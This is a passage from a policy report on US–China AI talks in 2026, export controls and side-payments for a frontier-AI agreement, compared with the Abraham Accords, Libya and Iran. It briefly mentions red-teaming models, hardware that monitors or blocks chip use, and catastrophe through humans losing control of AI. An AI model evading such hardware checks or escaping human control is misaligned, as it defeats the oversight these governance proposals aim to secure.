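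The tariff cuts were also less firm than the list implies. The White House spoke only of "consensus on recommendations" for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The White House also announced that the two leaders would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

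A hidden bargain seems unlikely. The tariff cuts covered the same value of goods on each side, so they roughly offset each other and left little to trade for AI commitments. Those commitments were also small, since the two governments promised only to exchange views and set up the channel. Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government hardly needs a concession in exchange for promises this small, so the lack of linkage in September is little evidence of what China would want in return for limiting its training runs.

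Xi hinted at two things he wanted. At the White House he said the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This sounds like a complaint about export controls. He also asked Washington to handle Taiwan with caution, to lay a foundation for strategic cooperation. Neither remark was a formal condition, but the second suggests that Beijing might demand a concession on Taiwan before making a large commitment on AI.

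### The November chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Tension over AI grew in the autumn. In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's protest. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips.

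The rule closed a gap in the export controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could train models on them by renting computing power from foreign data centers. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) that overseas data centers supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China now have 90 days to get an American license. US officials will review applications case by case.

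EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain data-center access. American export rules use TPP to measure processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues would cover any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

The Chinese foreign ministry said the rule went against "common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said it departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet none of the eight results from September mentions chips. Beijing may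 have taken the trade truce to include a promise of no new export controls. If so, the two governments understood the truce differently, much as Israel and the UAE disagreed within hours about what Israel had promised.

The presidents discussed AI despite the quarrel. In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. He showed no interest in a wider agreement, to judge by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

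The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Bessent added that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the agreement, which comes close to denying any linkage.

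The tariff cuts were still unfinished after Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

China responded to the new rule by threatening unspecified countermeasures, and two days later Xi asked for more contact on AI. If the two governments had agreed on an enforcement linkage between AI cooperation and chip policy, China could have suspended the AI dialogue in response. Keeping the two issues separate has helped the talks survive. But the talks are also easy to continue during a dispute because they require so little of either government, and China would probably be much less patient if it had American inspectors in its data centers.

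### The debate over chips for safety

On the day Trump arrived in Beijing, Scott Singer argued that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger AI safety measures. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He prefers narrow talks on extreme risks, beginning with how to test models for them. The two sides could compare ways of organizing "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They would not share specialist knowledge of fields like biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

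Singer thinks this conversation is now possible because China takes extreme risks more seriously than it did in 2024. For instance, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

The reasoning seems to be that the United States need not offer China concessions for doing what is already in China's interest. This is persuasive for shared testing methods, which demand little of China and could protect it too, but much less so for a ban on large training runs, which China would see as a loss. In September 2026, according to Stan, Beijing dismissed even the AI industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. An agreement with real limits would probably need some concession to China, even if chips are the wrong one.

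Singer says little about why chips would be a bad payment, but others have given reasons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States. Anthropic argued in May that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models and that Chinese developers could narrow the American lead to a few months if they found ways around the controls. (Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.)

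Chips are also the main input to the frontier AI that the agreement would limit. Giving China chips in exchange for its agreement would make it a stronger rival, and in Gan's model a stronger rival is harder to deter from cheating. China would also keep the chips if the agreement collapsed.

Chips do have advantages as a side-payment. Washington can release them in installments and stop if China breaks its promises, which fits Kapstein's advice to treat a side-payment as a flow. The administration can also change export controls without a Senate vote, although a later administration could change them back. The Fudan researchers call the issue the most "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks, because anyone can check whether chips have arrived.

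### Pressure as a way to get a deal

Another group of Americans would keep the controls and use them as pressure. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) bases this case on conversations with Communist Party advisers, AI lab directors and security strategists in China. All of them complained first about export controls, then about restrictions on remote computing, then about blacklisted companies, and then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. The article concludes that Trump's approach is working. Bessent made a similar argument in May, saying that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China was interested in guardrails.

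The complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt, but not that China would accept a limit on its own AI to end them. Managing risk is a much smaller request, and it could mean little more than the talks already held. The Townhall writer reports telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The reply resembles the lesson that North Korea drew from Libya's disarmament.

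China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay and runner-up for the Jimmy Carter Prize, explains why economic pressure on China has mostly failed. Following the political scientist William Norris, it argues that pressure works only when the target needs the trade more than the other side does, cannot buy the product elsewhere, and can accept the concession being demanded. American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. Intel, Qualcomm and other chipmakers earned more in China than at home, supply chains moved through countries like Vietnam and Mexico, and China retaliated by restricting rare earths. Beijing would not give up its national goal of self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing.

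The essay is more hopeful about AI safety, because both countries share the danger and only about two dozen organizations work at the frontier. It recommends modest steps, such as testing new models against agreed red lines. A cap on training would demand far more, and China might well see it as another attempt to hold the country back.

### What China wants from Washington

China's priorities have changed since Geneva. Trivium China, a research firm, concluded after the May summit that Beijing no longer treated relief from the chip controls as a top priority. The controls force Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, which helps China become self-reliant, so officials can tolerate them as long as Washington does not suddenly tighten them. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise finds that Beijing wants to prevent new tariffs and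 export controls.

Chinese officials also describe the controls as unfair in themselves. In *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, Foreign Minister Wang (2026) said that "fairness" between the two countries includes "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages". If Beijing thinks it is entitled to buy chips freely, it will be reluctant to give something in return for permission to buy them. The Fudan researchers similarly write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

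Such permission may be worth little, as the H200 shows. Washington allowed each approved buyer up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 for ten buyers. Nvidia had delivered none by late May. In July an American trade official said very few had reached China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips.

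China already had a partial substitute in its own AI chips, which made up more than 41% of shipments in the Chinese market in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 can run on several of them. The invented numbers from the start of this report illustrate the effect on a bargain. In that example, the reluctant state lost 3 by accepting a limit on AI and gained 5 from the other side's concession, while the other side lost 2 by making that concession.

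| China's position | Value of chip access to China | China's result with an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| No chips of its own | 5 | +2 |
| Its own chips meet part of the need | 2 | −1 |
| The same, and imports would also hold back its chipmakers | 1 | −2 |

In the last row, the payment still costs the United States 2 but is worth only 1 to China. Washington would have to triple it, at a cost of 6, for China to break even, assuming China wanted three times as many chips. Only the United States could remove Sudan from the American terrorism list or give Morocco American recognition of its claim to Western Sahara, so those concessions did not lose value while the parties negotiated. Access to American chips, however, loses value as Chinese chips improve, and so does the threat to withhold it. The export controls speed this up by giving Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips.

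The H200 is limited evidence of Chinese demand for American chips. It is not Nvidia's best chip, and Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". The Fudan researchers attribute part of China's reluctance to the American terms, because the required testing in the United States raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Better chips on better terms might find more buyers. Chinese companies also rented enough American chips abroad that Washington wrote a rule against it, and Beijing's loud protests suggest that this access was valuable.

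Chinese companies therefore seem to value American chips more than their government does, but the government would have to sign any agreement. It was blocking chips that its companies had permission to buy, so it is unlikely to give up frontier training to get more of them. A promise not to add new controls might appeal to it more. Like Israel's suspension of annexation, this would be a concession made by not acting, and Washington could renew it for as long as China kept its side of the agreement. After the November rule, Beijing would probably want the promise in writing.

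## Ratification, public support and what lasted

Beijing might want a written promise about chips because it expects one to last longer than an unwritten promise. The Abraham Accords look fragile because most of the American side-payments were executive commitments, and large majorities of Moroccans and Sudanese oppose recognizing Israel. But Israel's parliament approved the agreements with the UAE and Bahrain by wide margins, and the American concessions were more popular than normalization itself. Arab Barometer's *MENA Publics and the Future of Normalization with Israel* (2025), from a polling network at Princeton and the University of Michigan, notes that citizens of the recipient countries had long wanted these concessions.

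### Who ratified what

The treaty between Israel and the UAE is the most formal agreement in the Accords. Under Article 10 of the White House text, it takes effect only after both countries have ratified it by their own procedures and exchanged the ratification documents. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, approved it 80-13 on October 15, 2020, after nearly nine hours of debate, according to Ahren's *Knesset approves UAE normalization 80-13; mainly Arab party is sole opposition*. All 13 opponents belonged to the mainly Arab Joint List, and 27 members did not vote. The Israeli cabinet ratified the treaty later that month, according to JURIST's *Israel Cabinet approves normalization agreement with Bahrain* (2020).

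The UAE cabinet endorsed the treaty on October 19 and began the process of issuing a federal decree to ratify it (Dubai Protocol's *UAE Cabinet approves Resolution endorsing Abraham Accords Peace Agreement* (2020)). The Emirati official who explained the steps to Ahren did not mention a vote by an elected legislature.

The Knesset vote was therefore better evidence that the treaty would last than the Emirati decree, which only confirmed what everyone already knew, that the country's rulers wanted it. The vote showed that Netanyahu's rivals supported the treaty too, so a change of government was unlikely to end it. Yair Lapid, then leader of the opposition, called it "a good agreement and a real achievement". He became foreign minister the next year and opened Israel's embassy in Abu Dhabi.

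The Knesset's vote was the strongest ratification in the Accords, but it did not cover the side-payments, including the two main things the UAE got in return. Netanyahu told members that the treaty had no secret annex, while the United States was preparing to sell the UAE F-35s. Moshe Ya'alon, a former defense minister, boycotted the vote because he thought the government had not shown members the full agreement.

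Bahrain and Israel established relations on October 18 through a joint communiqué, accompanied by memorandums on subjects such as air services and visas, according to the Trump administration's *Joint Statement by President Trump, King Hamad bin Isa Al Khalifa* (2020). The Knesset approved the agreement 62 to 14 on November 10, and all the opposition again came from the Joint List, according to Ahren's *With large majority, Knesset approves normalization agreement with Bahrain* (2020). Morocco used a joint declaration instead of a treaty. Sudan signed only the general Abraham Accords Declaration, so it had no bilateral agreement to ratify.

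### How American commitments end

An American president can make a commitment to another state by treaty, by statute or on executive authority. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 opponents can stop it. Leaving a treaty is much easier. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though lawyers disagree about whether that restriction is constitutional.

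A statute needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Only another statute can repeal it. Legal rights granted by statute, such as Sudan's immunity from most terrorism lawsuits, are therefore well protected, because courts can apply the law without further help from the president. Money is less secure because officials still have to pay it out, and they stopped paying Sudan's aid after the coup.

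A president can make an executive commitment alone, and a successor can withdraw it the same way. Congress reviews some of these commitments, including large arms sales, removals from the terrorism list and nuclear cooperation agreements. But a president can veto a resolution to block one, as Trump threatened to do over the F-35s. If every senator votes, a president needs 67 votes to approve a treaty but only 34 to sustain a veto that protects an executive deal.

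This makes executive deals attractive to presidents who face a hostile Senate, as Obama did over Iran. The recipient gets less from them, because those 34 senators protect a deal only while the president still wants it.

### What Arab publics thought

Arab Barometer and the Doha Institute have repeatedly polled people in Morocco and Sudan. Arab Barometer asks whether they favor "the normalization of relations between Arab states and Israel", as worded in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Arab Attitudes Toward Normalization and the Abraham Accords*. The Doha Institute's *Arab Opinion Index 2024-25* reports whether they support their own country recognizing Israel.

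| Country | Pollster | In favor before October 2023 | In favor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Arab Barometer | 31% (2021–22) | 13% (2023–24) |
| Morocco | Doha Institute | 20% (2022) | 6% (2024–25) |
| Sudan | Arab Barometer | 39% (2021–22) | No survey, because of the war |
| Sudan | Doha Institute | 13–23% (2013–2022) | 7% (2024–25) |
| Saudi Arabia | Doha Institute | 5% (2022) | 4% (2024–25) |

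The wording of the question evidently matters, since the two polls, taken at about the same time, differ by 11 points for Morocco. But both found that support there fell by more than half. The samples are reasonably large. The Doha Institute interviewed 40,130 people face to face in 15 countries between November 2024 and August 2025, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. Arab Barometer's latest surveys covered 1,200 to 1,600 adults per country (Robbins, 2026, *Regional Public Views & Great Power Competition Amid Escalating Conflict*).

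The early figures suggest that side-payments can win some public support. In 2021–22, Morocco and Sudan were the only countries surveyed where more than a fifth of people favored normalization. University graduates were more favorable than people with less schooling, by 28 points in Morocco and 13 in Sudan. Arab Barometer infers that graduates knew more about what their country had received. This is plausible, but graduates also differ in income and politics. Arab Barometer's *How Do MENA Citizens View Normalization With Israel?* also reports that no more than about a quarter of people in any country followed the subject at least a fair amount.

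American recognition of Morocco's claim to Western Sahara may have raised Moroccan support for normalization with Israel, but any gain was lost during the war in Gaza. Support fell to 13% even though the recognition was still in force. Arab Barometer attributes nearly all of the fall to the war. Among Moroccans who called Israel's campaign a genocide, 9% favored normalization, compared with 31% of those who called it a conflict. The timing of the fall is better evidence of the war's effect than this comparison, because people who already favored relations with Israel may have been more likely to choose the milder word.

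Concessions to the Palestinians might win more public support for normalization than other concessions. Arab Barometer's *Gaza War and Regional Escalation Reshape Public Opinion Across MENA* (2026), based on surveys in late 2025, reports that support for normalization rises considerably when the question ties it to recognition of a Palestinian state. In the Doha Institute's polls, half of the few people who accepted recognizing Israel made it conditional on a Palestinian state.

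Neither organization has comparable figures for the UAE or Bahrain. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, polled both countries and found that nearly half of Emiratis and Bahrainis viewed the Accords positively in November 2020, but only about a quarter of Emiratis and a fifth of Bahrainis did by early 2022. If those polls are right, much of the early goodwill had gone before the war in Gaza began.

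### How far to trust the answers

People in authoritarian states may not tell an interviewer what they think. Respondents to the Doha Institute's latest survey rated their ability to criticize their government at 5.3 out of 10. Morocco's government has relations with Israel, so fear of the authorities should make Moroccans overstate their support for recognizing Israel or avoid answering. The 89% who said they opposed recognition probably did not say so out of fear of the government. They may instead have felt social pressure to oppose it, because expressing sympathy for Israel during the war could offend family, neighbors or the interviewer.

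Saudi opinion is harder to read because many respondents gave no answer. *Assessing Arab Public Opinion Toward the Palestinian Issue* reports that in the index's 2019–20 survey, 65% of Saudis opposed recognition, 6% supported it and 29% gave no opinion. In 2022, only 38% opposed it and 5% supported it, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, which leaves 57% without an answer. All Israel News reports that opposition rose to 68% in a survey during the war. By 2024–25 it was 61%, with 35% not answering.

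Support hardly changed over that period, while tens of percentage points shifted between opposition and non-response. Some Saudis may have changed their minds, but non-response was highest in 2022, when the government seemed to be warming to Israel, and lower after the government hardened its language. Semafor's *Saudis display mixed signals toward Israel in new survey* (2026) suggests that people who decline to answer may be avoiding a challenge to their rulers. If so, the polls partly measure what Saudis think they are allowed to say, and opposition in 2022 was higher than the reported 38%.

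The Sudan figures have a different problem. The Doha Institute surveyed people inside the country in November 2024, so it missed everyone who had fled abroad, and 47% of its respondents had been displaced. The institute is also not neutral about Israel. Its report refers, in its own words, to Israel's "colonial, racist, and expansionist nature". Its findings for Morocco deserve more trust because Arab Barometer, which has a different sponsor and asks a different question, found a similar fall.

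### Protest in Morocco

Morocco allows more public protest than the Gulf monarchies, so protests there offer a second way to judge public opinion. In September 2026, soon after the government agreed to open an embassy in Israel, the Moroccan Front for Support of Palestine and Against Normalization, a coalition, organized "three days of anger". The organizers counted rallies in about forty cities, and around a thousand people gathered in Casablanca, according to allAfrica's *Des manifestations dans une quarantaine de villes contre le rapprochement avec Israël* (2026). Police detained several protesters in Tangier (Israel National News' *Morocco* (2026)).

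The protests continued on November 13, when demonstrators outside parliament in Rabat objected to visits by Israeli military officials, according to the Moroccan news site Alyaoum24. On November 29 thousands marched in several cities, according to Safa, a Palestinian news agency.

A thousand people is a small crowd in Casablanca, which has more than three million residents, when nearly nine in ten Moroccans say they oppose recognizing Israel. Many people may oppose relations without caring enough to march, and others may fear arrest. One local organizer conceded that officials did not listen, but he took hope from the latest parliamentary election, in which he said parties opposed to normalization, such as the Islamist PJD, had gained votes and seats. The election is weak evidence of a turn against Israel because the PJD's own leader signed the 2020 declaration as prime minister, and Radio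 France Internationale attributes the party's recovery to a protest vote. The king also has the final say over foreign policy, so even a large opposition in parliament could not easily reverse normalization.

### The bargains side by side

| Bargain and payment | What was asked | Who paid | When payment fell due | Legal form | Cost of reversing it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: suspended annexation | Relations with Israel | Israel | Continuously from August 2020 | Joint statement | Low in law; high while Washington objects | No formal annexation |
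| UAE: F-35s | Relations with Israel | United States, by allowing the sale | Years after signing | Executive, with review by Congress | Low, because delay is enough | Dormant |
| Bahrain: terrorist designation, if it was a payment | Relations with Israel | United States | Three months after signing | Executive | Low | No reversal reported |
| Morocco: recognition of its claim | Relations with Israel | United States, at the Sahrawis' expense | Before signing | Proclamation | Low in law; high for relations with Morocco | In force |
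| Morocco: consulate | Relations with Israel | United States | After signing | Proclamation | None, because inaction is enough | Not opened |
| Sudan: delisting | Compensation and, in practice, relations with Israel | United States | Before relations opened | Executive, with review by Congress | A new finding on terrorism | In force; no relations with Israel |
| Sudan: aid and debt relief | Reforms and, in part, relations with Israel | United States and other creditors | Over several years | Statute for US aid; creditors' agreements for debt | Low, because suspension is enough | Most aid ended; debt relief unfinished |
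| Saudi Arabia: defense, arms and nuclear power | Relations with Israel | United States | Partly before any recognition | Executive, partly with review by Congress | Moderate, given the money and contracts at stake | Largely granted; no recognition |
| Libya: sanctions relief | End of its weapons programs | Mainly the United States | In stages, 2004–2006 | Executive | Low | Nuclear program gone; Gaddafi overthrown in 2011 |
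| Iran: sanctions relief | Nuclear limits and inspections | United States, European Union and UN | After verified first steps | Political commitment, endorsed by the Security Council | Low for a US president | Deal collapsed; sanctions restored |
| China: no known payment | Talks on AI | Nobody | Never | Leaders' understandings | Very low | Talks, but no limits |

### Why some payments lasted

Ratification explains little about which commitments lasted. None of the American side-payments was a treaty, so the treaty process cannot explain why some survived and others did not. Congress wrote two of Sudan's rewards, immunity and aid, into law, but only the immunity survived the coup. Ratification also made no apparent difference to the main commitments, since the UAE's ratified treaty and Morocco's joint declaration both survived the war in Gaza.

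The difficulty of reversal fits the outcomes better, although nearly every reward was legally easy to reverse. The contrast between Morocco's two rewards, recognition and the consulate, also appears in the other deals. The four rewards that continue by default have all lasted: recognition, Sudan's delisting and legal immunity, and Israel's suspension of annexation. Four that needed further decisions stalled: the consulate, the F-35s, Sudan's aid and most of its debt relief.

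The loan that cleared Sudan's arrears to the World Bank is an exception. It required action from the Biden administration, which followed through. A successor government can therefore still deliver a promised benefit that needs further work, if the benefit costs little and the successor wants to deliver it.

The president had to renew the main waivers behind American sanctions relief for Iran every few months. Trump, who had campaigned against the nuclear deal, therefore had to keep renewing them to stay in it. He did so for more than a year and then stopped. Relief that continued by default would have spared him those decisions and would not have lapsed through neglect, but it would not have stopped a president determined to leave.

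The best explanation for why relations with Israel have survived is that the governments involved still have an interest in keeping them. In a book on the Accords, reviewed by Arang Keshavarzian for MERIP in 2025, Elham Fakhro argues that they serve the security and commercial interests of a narrow elite. The UAE and Bahrain bought more than $853 million of Israeli arms in 2021 alone, and the UAE set aside $10 billion to invest in Israel. Both governments also tolerate little dissent, so public anger could not easily outweigh these interests.

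This explanation becomes circular if the only evidence of the parties' interest in an agreement is whether it lasted. The argument is stronger when the evidence of interest predates the outcome. The arms purchases came two years before the war in Gaza, and Vakil and Quilliam predicted before the war began that the Accords would hold. For Morocco the evidence is less clear, because recognition of its claim would have continued by default even if Biden had cared little about it.

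Public opinion affected how openly governments were willing to deal with Israel. *A Hidden Force in the Middle East* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), by members of Arab Barometer, argues that public opinion constrains normalization. After October 2023, Morocco lost its direct flights to Israel but kept its military cooperation. Bahrain did not recall its ambassador from Israel, but it left the post vacant from April 2025. Saudi Arabia kept its contacts with Israel out of public view. Hostile opinion seems to have made relations less visible without ending them, though it may also have kept Saudi Arabia from establishing formal relations.

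Quiet cooperation would be a poor substitute for full commitment to a frontier-AI agreement. Two governments can share intelligence in private and still get most of the benefit, but inspectors at a data center would be much harder to hide from a public that objected to them.

These cases are too few to settle the matter. Of the nine well-documented incentives for the UAE, Morocco and Sudan, eight fit the rule about what happens if nobody acts. If each outcome were a coin flip, at least eight would fit only about 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes independent outcomes and a rule stated in advance, whereas a single coup affected several of the five incentives for Sudan, and the rule comes from these same results. Most of the incentives also came from the United States, and only two presidents, Trump and Biden, decided what happened to them.

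These bargains also cannot show whether ratification protects a side-payment, because none of them includes a ratified payment that a later government wanted to cancel.

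## What a bundle for a frontier-AI agreement would need

In 2020 the United States offered states concessions in unrelated fields, such as arms sales and support for a territorial claim, in exchange for recognizing Israel. Most proposals for an AI agreement would instead offer reluctant states benefits from AI itself, such as chips, access to models or a share of the profits, and several would deny these benefits to states that stay out.

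### What existing proposals offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things a leading state could share: the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. The leading state could make any of these conditional on the recipient joining a safety agreement. But sharing technology can also intensify a race. If it narrows the gap between a leader and a follower, the follower may decide to compete when it would otherwise have considered the race lost.

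*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Financial aid is usually benefit-sharing. Power-sharing includes handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or granting a veto over how the leading AI state uses its most advanced systems. A state that gives up its own advanced AI program may insist on a share of power, because the leading state could otherwise stop the benefits and keep the technology. The essay also suggests bundling AI benefits with traditional ones such as security guarantees, and this proposal comes closest to the method of the Accords.

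In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes access to chips as the main incentive to join an agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to states without international safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would similarly allow sales of the best AI chips only to states that follow the rules of a new international AI agency. Governments would first record each chip in a registry, then audit its owners, then require security features on the chip, and, in the fourth phase, withhold chips from states outside the agency. The rule would cover less than 1% of high-end chips. Belfield expects chip-producing states to take part because they would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to undercut their own companies.

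The draft by Scher and colleagues is harsher toward outsiders. Only members could own or run chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members could respond to a forbidden project anywhere with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. In a companion article, MIRI, the institute behind the draft, adds some rewards for joining: time on the coalition's computers for socially useful work, technical help, and cost-sharing by richer members. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement.

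The threats make staying out of the agreement worse for a state, while the rewards make joining more attractive. Either could persuade a government to sign, but one that joins mainly to avoid sabotage has little reason to stay once it thinks it can defend its data centers.

### When a leading state would join

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements that would rely on a special processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. The paper also gives a simple condition for when a state would rather join an agreement than race.

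An equal agreement is worth 1 to each of two rivals. Winning an uncontrolled race is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0. The race may also end in a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI, with probability P(doom), and this is worth 0 to both. P(W|D) is a state's chance of winning if it races. The state joins if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom) as an example. With these values, a state with a 50% chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 from racing, so it joins. A leader with an 80% chance expects 1.08 and stays out. The break-even chance of winning is about 74%.

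They point out that a laggard could bring in such a leader by offering concessions that make the agreement worth more to it. In this example, the concessions would have to be worth slightly more than 0.08 to the leader. The laggard could give up that much and still come out well ahead, because it expects only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from racing and would gain 0.73 from an equal agreement. The results are very different if winning is worth more.

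| Value of winning, U(W) | Leader's expected value from racing | Concession the leader needs | Most the laggard would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 3.60 | 2.60 | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, a concession is enough if the leader gains as much from it as the laggard loses by making it. In the third row, the leader must gain at least two and a half times as much as the laggard loses. Issue linkage can sometimes achieve this, because governments value the same concession differently. In the last row, the leader would have to gain 26 times as much, which is hard to imagine.

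The result therefore depends heavily on U(W), which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie think it would be near 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. Their figure for P(doom) is also rough. It draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10% because they expect the risk to be higher if states do not cooperate.

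If the risk is high enough, the leader needs no payment. When U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is above one-third, even a state certain to beat its rival does better by joining. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W).)

They also concede that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI. If so, losing the race is worth more than 0, which makes racing more attractive. Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the United States and China each believed it had a 76% chance of winning, each would expect about 1.03 from racing and refuse an equal agreement, although they could not both be right.

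### What the United States and China would want

The United States offered other governments inducements to join the Accords in 2020. The entry condition reverses this role for a frontier-AI agreement, because the United States leads in AI and would be the one that needed persuading. China would have the most reason to offer inducements.

The United States would lose its lead and some of the military and commercial advantage that comes with it. China's own restraint would be the main compensation. China could add a lasting commitment to supply rare earths, which American manufacturers need and which cost China little to sell. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also let existing models stay in use. This is a concession to the United States, whose companies would keep the better models, though the draft does not describe it as one.

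That same term would be a drawback for China, which fears that a pause would lock it into second place. A written American promise not to add export controls might partly make up for this, and it would avoid the problems of compensating China with chips. China would probably also want equal standing. The draft gives it one of the first two seats on the Executive Council, with a veto, which is power-sharing in Justen's sense.

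Beijing may still not want a two-seat council. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a program led jointly by a Chinese researcher and a British-based one, calls for a system centered on the United Nations. It also criticizes export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that reduces room for cooperation. A two-seat council would give China more influence than a UN body would, but China could hardly present it to poorer countries as a victory for equal participation.

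As part of the bargain, Washington could promise not to add chip controls, and Beijing could promise not to add restrictions on rare earths. Both promises would be ongoing, and either government could suspend its own if the other broke the agreement.

### Chip suppliers and the Gulf

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would lose sales if the agreement reduced demand for AI chips and the machines that make them. Money could cover much of that loss. Justen suggests that the United States offer protection and financial benefits to supplier states such as Taiwan. Taiwan would need protection most, because its chip industry gives other countries a reason to care about its safety, and a long pause might weaken that reason. Only the United States could plausibly provide this protection, but any new American commitment to Taiwan would anger China. Beijing would find it easier to accept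 a guarantee to buy chips that members may still use.

The Gulf states are in a different position because they buy chips and want to host data centers. In their recent deals with Washington, they trade support for the American side in the competition with China for access to American technology. The Emirati company G42 agreed to cut ties with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a huge data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to keep American technology from reaching others and to invest in data centers in the United States. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

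The UAE and Saudi Arabia accepted limits on their access to chips, which Belfield had expected them to resent. The UAE had, however, refused restrictions on how it could use F-35s. One likely reason for the difference is that chips earn money and have few good substitutes, whereas the UAE could manage without the fighters.

Pax Silica applies the same idea to a group. The United States launched this coalition in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centers. Early signatories of its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026. Members get closer cooperation with the United States and with one another, and they promise to depend less on unreliable suppliers, in practice mostly China.

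These arrangements show that access to AI technology can change how governments handle their suppliers and security rules, but they do not require anyone to train smaller models. Each of the November 2025 permissions covered about 2,000 times as many chips as the 16-chip threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, even before counting the newer chips' greater speed. If the Gulf states were later asked to limit their data centers, they would compare the request with what they already had, as Saudi Arabia did after Washington gave it much of what it wanted without normalization.

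Pax Silica includes several states whose help an AI agreement would need to track chips. They could use the coalition's meetings to agree on a chip registry. But a coalition formed partly to reduce dependence on China would be an awkward body to enforce an agreement with China, so a separate organization would need to run the registry.

### Countries with little AI

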